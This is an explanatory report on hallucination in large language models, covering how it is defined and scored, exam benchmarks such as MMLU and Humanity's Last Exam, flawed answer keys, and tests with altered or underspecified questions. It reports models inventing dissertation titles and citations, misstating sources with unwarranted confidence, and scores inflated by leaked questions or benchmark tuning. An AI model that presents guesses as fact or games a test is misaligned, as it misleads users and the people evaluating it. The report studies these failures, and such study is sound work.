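# Hallucinated answers from large language models to academic questions: when accuracy holds and when it collapses

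## What a hallucinated answer is and how it is measured

A hallucinated answer is a false or unsupported statement that a large language model presents as fact. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer most standard exam questions correctly. When asked for the title of an obscure dissertation, or for a source to support a sentence in an essay, they can still give a false answer in the same confident tone as a correct one.

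The term "hallucination" predates chatbots. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to passages that the summarised document did not support. Once models could answer questions without a source document, people extended the term to cover false statements.

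### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model uses the question and the text written so far to compute the probability of each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process doesn't include consulting a reference work unless the developer has attached a search tool.

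The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labelled true or false. Large models rarely make mistakes in spelling or matching brackets, because these follow regular patterns. But a pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can reproduce it only if it appeared in the training text, and a single mention may not be enough. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, which includes training it to decline questions it cannot answer.

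In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if a model could supply it when shown the original passage up to the missing name. It counted as known only if the model could also answer questions about it without the passage, in two wordings and from both directions (where did this band first play, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when answering without intermediate reasoning. Encoding rates were only a few percentage points lower for little-known facts than for popular ones, but recall rates were often more than 25 points lower.

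Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, since encoding required only one success while recall required success on all four questions. Developers very probably train on Wikipedia, but a model may never have stored a finding that appears in only one journal article.

A model produces a fluent answer whether or not it has the relevant information, because in pretraining it must always guess the next word, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the fuller study behind that article by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format. The model had no information about any such person, but it continued with pickleball and added a definition of the game. In the chat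 format, where post-training takes effect, the same model replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. Post-training does not always work so well, partly because most tests reward guessing over leaving an answer blank.

### Four kinds of failure

In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku got a fact wrong. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not co-write it. The guess was reasonable, since Karpathy works in the same field. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model declined to name one.

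An invented reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, as reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard, and Llama gave a third title, from MIT. All three titles and years were wrong, though any of the answers could pass in a bibliography.

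In a content failure, the reference is real but does not contain the claim the model attributes to it. This is harder to catch because a reader who looks up the reference will find it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models answer at length and must cite their sources, gives an example involving SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), and then described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper, however, requires that the answers not change over time.

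The remaining kind of failure can occur only when a text is supplied with the question. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the FDA rejected it. Researchers call a contradiction of the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination, and they usually call falsehoods that the text can neither confirm nor refute extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination can be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is the correct year but contradicts the text.

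### Where researchers draw the line

Not every wrong answer is a hallucination on every definition. Fan and colleagues exclude reasoning errors (their example is 1+1=3), stale training data, and searches that fetch the wrong documents, on the grounds that these test different abilities. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of the field, count logical inconsistencies as hallucinations, and even count true statements that a model reached by faulty reasoning. Kalai and colleagues include a case that looks a lot like a reasoning slip: asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. (There is one.)

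Researchers also disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination. A model whose training text ends in 2023 may name Tokyo as the latest city to host the Summer Olympics. The answer is false, but it agrees with the training text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) would not call it a hallucination, because it defines the term as conflict with the training data or the supplied text, and treats agreement with the world separately, as "factuality".

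The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because outsiders seldom see the training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by drawing their questions from Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned something different from another source, so an answer that contradicts Wikipedia may still agree with the training data.

Liu and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for cases where the model's internal picture of the world is wrong, and distinguish these from cases where training has made an uncertain model sound confident. However, their formal definition counts any output containing at least one false claim, and a reader who sees a wrong date cannot tell which of the two caused it.

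Most question-and-answer tests compare the answer with a reference answer and mark any conflict as wrong, whatever the cause. Careful question-writing narrows the possible causes. SimpleQA, for instance, includes only questions whose answers don't change over time and were available by the end of 2023.

### Marking an answer sheet

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of short factual questions from the company Artificial Analysis, sort answers into four grades. One of their questions asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct, being right but too coarse; "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain without checking a table counts as an abstention, which means declining to answer or replying that one does not know. Write $c$, $p$, $i$ and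 $a$ for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

Suppose that on a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model gets 60 right, gets 28 wrong and declines 12, with no partially correct answers. Its accuracy is 60% and its abstention rate is 12%. The hallucination rate is the share of the 40 questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, which is 28 of 40, or 70%. The net score is 60 minus 28, or 32.

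Of the model's 88 answers, 28 were wrong, which is 32%, though a reader who hears "a 70% hallucination rate" will probably think that 70% were wrong. (The match with the net score of 32 is a coincidence.) The rate is easy to misread because researchers use the same name for different fractions. Bang and colleagues report a hallucination rate "when not refused", which divides by the answers given, as does one of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026). OpenAI's post divides by all questions and also calls the result the rate of hallucination. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, counts refusals among the incorrect answers, so on this sheet it gives the same fraction as Jackson and colleagues.

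| Wrong answers as a share of | On the invented sheet | Result | Called a hallucination rate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions not answered correctly | 28 of 40 | 70% | Jackson and colleagues; *MedMemoryBench* |
| answers given | 28 of 88 | 32% | Bang and colleagues; *KGHaluBench* |
| all questions | 28 of 100 | 28% | OpenAI |

From here on, "hallucination rate" means the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly. It measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, so it can be a poor guide to everyday reliability. A model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and never declines, has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines the other 81 has a rate of 10%, though nearly half of the answers it gives are false.

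Accuracy alone is also an inadequate measure, as OpenAI's 2025 figures for SimpleQA show. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but by the formulas above its hallucination rate is 99%, against 33% for the newer one, and its net score is −51, against −4.

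The net score combines knowledge and restraint in one number, but it arbitrarily sets the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one. Wei and colleagues describe a general version in which the penalty can vary. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of the answers it gives are right, and the invented sheet would score 60 − 252 = −192 points. A model that declined every question would have a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues concede would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

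Which model looks best can depend on the measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

The grading also has weaknesses. SimpleQA marks an answer wrong if any part of it contradicts the reference answer, even if the model hedges, so "I think it was this player, but I am not totally sure" counts the same as an unhedged answer. MedMemoryBench detects refusals by matching stock phrases, so it could count an unusually worded refusal as a confident error.

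Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 75% confidence, three quarters of them are correct. The invented sheet has no confidence column, so we can't calculate calibration from it. If the model had given 90% confidence for each of its 88 answers, about 79 would have to be correct for it to be well calibrated, but only 60 are. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the models consistently overstated it. They also asked a model the same question 100 times and checked whether the most frequent answer was right about as often as it appeared. For OpenAI's o1-preview, in 2024, the frequency of that answer roughly matched its accuracy.

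### Forms of question

A closed-book question is one that a model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or search. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reprints one from AA-Omniscience about the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding coined the expression "the myth of the endogenously given". The model is instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. The year is a niche fact, meaning one that rarely appears in public text.

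Supplied context is text that comes with the question, either pasted in by the user or fetched by a search system. An error then means that the model misread or ignored an answer it was given. Fan and colleagues note that a test of this kind also measures whether the model obeys an instruction to stick to the text, which is not quite the same as a tendency to make things up.

Measured accuracy also depends on the format of the answer. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A short-answer question requires the model to produce a name, date or number itself. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. SimpleQA uses short answers because they are easy to mark, but Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on them will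 also be accurate over several paragraphs.

An answer to an open-ended question may contain dozens of claims, some true and some not, so it cannot simply be marked right or wrong. Fan and colleagues use a language model to split each answer into separate claims, then check whether each claim's cited source exists and supports it. The share of claims that fail either check is the unsupported-claim rate, which they also call a hallucination rate. If 20 claims can be checked and 5 fail, the rate is 25%. The rate includes only claims the model made, so a model gets no direct credit for leaving out what it does not know, and the 25% is not comparable to the 70% from the answer sheet.

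## Exam benchmarks from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam: accuracy by subject

The claim that language models answer most exam questions correctly is based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Developers and outside testers run them on each new model. Most of these tests measure only accuracy, so the scores provide very little information about how a model responds when it can't answer a question correctly.

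### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA

In September 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*), a test of about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 43.9% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. By 2024 the leading models scored above 90%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, Codesota's overview of such tests. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them.

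MMLU-Pro followed in June 2024, with 12,000 harder questions in 14 subjects. Each question has ten options, which lowers the expected score from random guessing from 25% to 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 72.6% at launch. About a year and a half later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1%, and Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its Intelligence Index, an average over several benchmarks, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports.

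David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA (2023) so that a search engine would be of little help. Specialists wrote its graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in each question's field got about 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got about 34%, even with access to the web, and the best GPT-4 set-up of the time got 39%.

Most testers now use GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 of these questions. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), like many other sources, gives the 65% and 34% as results for Diamond, but those figures come from the larger pool. Rein and colleagues picked the Diamond questions partly because experts had answered them correctly, so a model that scores 70% on Diamond has not necessarily beaten the experts. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as legacy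 tests.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025 as a harder replacement. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote questions, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. The organizers tested each question on several leading models before any human reviewed it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing.

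More than 70,000 attempts to write questions for Humanity's Last Exam produced about 13,000 that the models failed to answer correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, which yielded 2,500 public questions and a private set. According to the test's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

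One surviving question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Both require specialist knowledge, and a model could not work out the tendon count by reasoning alone. But a mathematics question defines an unusual object in category theory and asks how many such objects exist in a given case, which a model could in principle work out from the definition.

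When Humanity's Last Exam launched, GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right. The best model, DeepSeek R1, got 8.5%, but was tested only on the text-only questions because it could not read images. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 25.3%. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%, based on the company's own runs on 2,158 text-only questions. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses all 2,500 questions, the highest score in late November 2026 was 54.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 46.1%.

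### Which subjects are hardest

In 2020 the hard subjects for a language model were the ones with calculations. GPT-3's results on MMLU ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, about the level of chance, and nine of its ten worst subjects were technical ones that relied on mathematics. Four years later the order had largely turned round. When Yubo Wang and colleagues introduced MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o got about 76% in mathematics and 75% in physics, against 70% in history and 51% in law. (Engineering, at 55%, did not fit the pattern.)

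A likely reason is that models had learned to write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps much more with calculations than with recalling legal rules. But nobody has matched the questions across subjects for difficulty, so part of the gap between law and physics may be due to harder law questions.

HLE's headline score mostly measures performance in technical subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9% and chemistry 7%. If a model improved from 20% to 60% in mathematics alone, its overall score would rise by 16 points, compared with less than 4 for the same improvement in the humanities and social sciences. The overall score could therefore have risen from 3% to 55% even if progress was much slower on questions like the one about the hummingbird.

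HLE-Diamond, a newer version of the test, divides its questions evenly between reasoning and knowledge, but Scale Labs' leaderboard combines the two halves in a single score. In October 2026 the top three scores were 60.6%, 55.0% and 53.2%, the last from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The margins of error, about three points either way, imply a test of roughly 1,000 questions. These results don't show whether knowledge is now the weaker half, because a total of 60.6% could come from 80% on reasoning and 41% on knowledge, or from equal scores on both.

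### University courses and world history

Benchmark questions differ somewhat from the ones students meet in exams. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on real assessment questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. GPT-4 answered 65.8% correctly on average. The researchers also tried several wordings of their instructions to the model, and at least one wording produced a correct answer for 85.1% of the questions.

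The lower figure better reflects what a student would have scored. To reach 85.1%, a student would have to know which of several conflicting answers was right, and would then hardly need the model. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures reflect performance in 2023 and 2024, and current models would very probably do better on the same papers.

History is a useful comparison because reasoning can do little to make up for a missing fact. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions from Seshat, a database in which historians and archaeologists record what is known about some 600 past societies. The questions cover the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. A typical question names a society and a feature, such as a type of armour, and the model must choose whether the feature was present,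 absent, inferred present or inferred absent.

Of the seven models, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 46%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest, at 33.6%. Random guessing would give 25%. The models did better on earlier periods than on later ones. Accuracy varied less by region, but the more advanced models did best on the Americas and worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa.

In one case, GPT-4 Turbo said that ancient Egypt had scale armour in a period about 1,500 years before it arrived there. Maria del Rio-Chanona, one of the researchers, suggested that models extrapolate from prominent history and have trouble retrieving more obscure facts. The armour error fits that explanation, since popular accounts of Egypt seldom separate one millennium from another.

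The history test marks a model wrong for correctly saying that a feature was absent if the historians had only inferred the absence. Most readers would accept some of the 54% of answers marked wrong, so the 46% score in history is not directly comparable with the 65.8% at EPFL. The marking rule is a weaker explanation for the low scores for Africa and Oceania, because it applied to every region.

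### Calibration error

Unlike most exam benchmarks, HLE also measures calibration. The model is instructed to give its reasoning, its answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then extracts the answer and confidence and judges whether the answer matches the key. Under the grading instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the original paper, o3-mini is to record a confidence of 100% if the response gives none.

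The scoring program sorts a model's answers by stated confidence and cuts the list into bins of about 100 answers. In each bin $b$ it compares the average confidence, $\bar{c}_b$, with the share of answers that were correct, $a_b$. It squares each gap, averages the squares with a weight for the number of answers in the bin, and takes the square root:

$$\text{calibration error}=100\cdot\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\bar{c}_b-a_b)^2}$$

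Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in the bin and $N$ is the total number of answers. This is a root-mean-square (RMS) error, and zero is the best possible value.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, split by confidence into two bins of 100. In the less confident bin, its average stated confidence is 30% and it gets 20% right, a gap of 10 points. In the more confident bin, its average stated confidence is 95% and it gets 25% right, a gap of 70 points. The average of the squared gaps is $(10^2+70^2)/2=2{,}500$, and the calibration error is the square root of that, 50. The plain average of the gaps would be 40. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so a group of very confident errors still raises the calibration error substantially when many other answers have modest confidence.

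| Model | Accuracy on HLE | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Highest accuracy, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 |
| Second-highest accuracy, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 |

The first six rows come from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and the last two from Scale Labs. GPT-4o's calibration error is close to the worst possible for its accuracy, since a model that got 2.7% right and always stated 100% confidence would have an error of 97. The two leading models of November 2026 differ more in calibration than in accuracy. The gap between a model's average stated confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its RMS error, so the second model's average confidence was at most about 67%, while the first model's could have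 been as high as 94%. Someone deciding which answers to check might well prefer the second model, although it got fewer questions right.

Scale Labs treats high calibration error combined with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination. That's reasonable for a model that states 90% confidence and is almost always wrong, but the choice of questions complicates it. If a model states 80% confidence on a large set of ordinary questions and gets 80% of them right, it will still look wildly overconfident when scored only on the questions it got wrong. The organisers filtered the questions in much this way, so the launch figures exaggerate how overconfident the models of the day were in normal use. The filter cannot explain as much of GPT-5's calibration error of 50, or the current leader's 39, because those models came later and were not used in the filtering.

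A model can have a low calibration error even when its stated confidence does not help anyone tell correct answers from false ones. For example, a model that gets 45% of questions right and states 45% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error close to zero.

### Wrong answer keys

All these scores depend on the answer key being right. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had people recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contained an error. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had one. Differences of a point or two between models that score above 90% on MMLU therefore mean little, and virology scores are especially unreliable.

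The problem is worse in HLE. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, compared the text-only chemistry and biology questions with the published literature and concluded that about 30% of the official answers were probably wrong. According to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, HLE's organisers partly replicated the result, and their own review of these fields put the share at about 18%. The two estimates differ partly because experts can disagree about whether a paper refutes an answer or only complicates it.

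The physics questions have similar faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 HLE physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible, so a physicist who answered every question correctly would have scored 84%. It also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, requires the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

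In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists examine all 2,500 questions on the test, along with their answers and worked solutions. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the corrections affected only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, so the number of corrected answer keys is lower than 1,143.

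For example, one computer science question had a wrong answer key, so models lost the point for answering correctly. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a fast "draft" model proposes the next tokens and a slower "target" model accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of proposals the target would accept if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 1, because rounding differences in the hardware can make the two models' outputs differ slightly. But the question was about the theoretical share, which is exactly 1.

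Zhai and colleagues then ran several models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and from 33% to 43% across the whole text-only test. These increases imply that about a quarter of the text-only questions had changed in a way that could affect the score. The corrections also made the models look better calibrated. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the changed questions, for example, fell from 63 to 28. Some of the apparent confident errors were therefore correct answers given with confidence.

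These gains may be overstated. The auditors, who work at Alibaba and include members of the team that makes the Qwen models, had leading models attempt each question eight times and used the results to find suspicious answer keys. Human experts made the final decisions, but a procedure that focuses on questions where models disagree with the key tends to find errors that lowered the models' scores, and is less likely to find a wrong key that the models happen to match. The corrections barely changed the ranking of the seven models with published results, with Gemini 3 Pro first and Grok 4.1 last both before and after, so HLE apparently ranked the models more reliably than it measured how much they knew.

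The audit also limits what HLE can show about individual subjects. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, the checkers judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, they could not decide whether most of the answers were correct, and confirmed fewer than 30%. A model's low score on humanities questions is weak evidence that it lacks knowledge if specialists with time and reference works can't tell whether the official answers are correct.

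### Selection and leaked questions

HLE's filter probably increased the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter as a hard one. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had wrong keys and all of them passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but the audits suggest that they missed many.

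The same filter made the launch scores hard to interpret. The organisers had removed questions that models could answer, so GPT-4o's 2.7% understates the share of expert-level questions it could answer. They acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero show little progress. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so some of the early correct answers were probably to questions that a model had failed by chance during the filtering. The rise to 55% reflects both this effect and real improvement, though chance could hardly account for more than a small part of it.

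Leaked questions, by contrast, can raise scores. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, and a model may reproduce an answer it has seen. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* names this contamination as one possible reason for the near-perfect scores on older tests. Developers may also tune their models towards particular benchmarks, deliberately or not, which a University of Sydney commentary (January 2026) compares to cramming for an exam. This tuning can raise a score without any leak, and the gain may not carry over to questions that people actually ask.

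HLE's organisers kept some questions private to detect memorisation, since a model that had memorised the public questions should do noticeably worse on the private ones. But Scale Labs does not publish models' results on the private set, so outsiders cannot make the comparison. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released HLE-Rolling, an updated version that incorporates a year of corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder held-out ones. Its scores are not directly comparable with the older ones because both the errors and the difficulty have changed.

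Even when the answer key is correct and no questions have leaked, 97% accuracy doesn't show whether a model always fails the same few questions or occasionally fails any of them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) with 544 prompts that most people would find easy, arranged in groups of four related versions. The five best models got 96–98% right on single attempts. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions, the average fell to 85.8%. Of the errors, 73% involved reading images, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam, so the result applies less directly to written exams. Rewording a text-only multiple-choice question can also lower accuracy.

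## The same knowledge asked in a different form

### "None of the other answers"

Changing a single option in an exam question can sharply lower a model's accuracy. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer to 68 of them. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one example, a question about a newborn with an inward-turning foot. The original answer was "Reassurance", because the condition usually resolves on its own.

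Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, modified | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

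These figures come from the article's table. The article's text assigns three of the drops to different models, and Dolan repeats that version, but only the table's figures add up. The published confidence intervals are also slightly off. Their endpoints are all multiples of 1/74 instead of 1/68, so they apparently come from a somewhat larger set of questions.

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that really reasoned would do equally well on both. They take the drops as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead. But in the original version a model only has to find the best option, while in the modified one it has to reject all the others, including the second best. Exam questions often ask for the "most appropriate" next step, and a second-best step may look acceptable. Doctors would probably lose some marks too, but the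 experiment did not include any.

It also lacked a control for the unfamiliar phrase. *LANTERN* (2026), which tests how small changes to questions affect accuracy, includes one. Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly improved most models' results on all but one of the benchmarks, while replacing the right option reduced accuracy more than any other change in the study. The phrase alone therefore doesn't explain the drop.

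The closest test of newer models is Kim and Jung's *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026). They deleted the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and that a wrong choice would lose a point while abstaining would not. Among the questions each model had answered correctly in every run of the original test, Claude Sonnet 5 still chose a wrong option on 19%, GPT-5 on 10% and Gemini 3 Flash on 9%.

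This is better evidence than the medical experiment, because a wrong number is clearly wrong and the models had already shown they could find the right one. The instructions had a large effect, although changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference. When the instructions mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was invalid, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions. On a set of 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% in mathematics, though a leftover option is more likely to be defensible outside mathematics.

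### Questions with a missing detail

People often leave necessary details out of their questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the answers of five open-weight models (models anyone can download). The test used 142 factual questions, 78 on general knowledge and 64 on specialist subjects. Each question had a complete form and an underspecified form that omitted the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers.

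The models answered 59.9% of the complete questions correctly and 38.5% wrongly, and almost never declined. They answered 31.8% of the underspecified questions correctly and 34.5% wrongly, and asked for the missing detail or declined on the other 33.7%. Errors rose from 39.1% to 52.0% of the answers they gave.

The hallucination rate, as defined earlier, moves in the opposite direction. Of the questions the models didn't get right, they answered about 96% wrongly in the complete form but only 51% in the underspecified form, because they often recognised that something was missing. Both human raters had at first marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers relabelled 247 replies before the final analysis.

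The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers, with words such as "I think" or "might", and 11.1% of their right ones. Most wrong answers were plain statements, and only 2.1% used words like "definitely". Across both forms of question, about 44% of the answers were wrong, and discarding every hedged answer would have lowered this only to 40%. Wrong answers to underspecified questions were hedged about as often as wrong answers to complete ones, so a reader could not tell from the wording that a model had guessed who "this chief" was.

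Three of the four hypotheses held:

- Errors on underspecified specialist questions exceeded errors on clear general ones by at least 15 points (the gap was 38).
- Models sounded sure when they were wrong, in the limited sense that most errors had no hedge.
- Specialist questions had an error rate at least 10 points higher than general ones in every model (the gaps were 21 to 25 points).

The fourth prediction was that answers would depend on who was asking or being described, and the results were mixed. Models that used a gendered pronoun usually called nurses "she" and engineers "he". But the models gave physicians and patients answers of similar length, and claiming expertise did not reduce the number of safety warnings.

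The two sets of questions behind the 38-point gap differ in subject as well as vagueness, so the gap doesn't show how much of the harm comes from vagueness alone. The paired design isolates that effect by asking each question in both a complete and an underspecified form. In 469 cases, a model answered both forms of a question. It was right only on the complete form in 97 of these cases, and right only on the underspecified form in 20.

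But the error rate on these vague questions partly measures how well a model guesses what the questioner had in mind. "Of which tribe was this chief?" has no single answer, yet the answer key still lists Geronimo's tribe. A model that answers "Sioux" may still know which tribe Geronimo belonged to. Some shortened questions also contained stronger clues than others.

The evidence on subject difficulty is weaker. The models got 57.4% of their answers to specialist questions wrong, compared with 34.0% for general ones. But most of the general questions came from the quiz collection TriviaQA, while more than half of the specialist ones came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The gap may therefore reflect trick questions as much as specialist subjects. Fourteen questions, all from MMLU, also referred to answer options that the researchers hadn't included, and 92% of answers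 to them were wrong even in the complete form. Leaving these questions out makes little difference to either gap, but it doesn't correct for the difference in sources.

### False premises and questions with no answer

A question can also be complete but have no answer. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a test of 827 questions in Arabic, includes the question of when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule. Saudi Arabia was never a colony, so a model has to reject the question instead of supplying a date. Another question is whether one may fast on the tenth of the month of Muharram if it coincides with Eid, which is impossible in the Islamic calendar. Some models ignored the contradiction and gave a ruling on the fast.

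Human annotators checked the answers of 17 models. Questions with a false premise or confusing wording drew false answers from every model, while straightforward knowledge questions generally drew the fewest. The results by question type appear only in a chart, but exact figures are available for the 360 questions designed to mislead, which include all those with a false premise. GPT-5 gave false answers to 31% of these and 25% of all questions, which works out to 21% of the rest.

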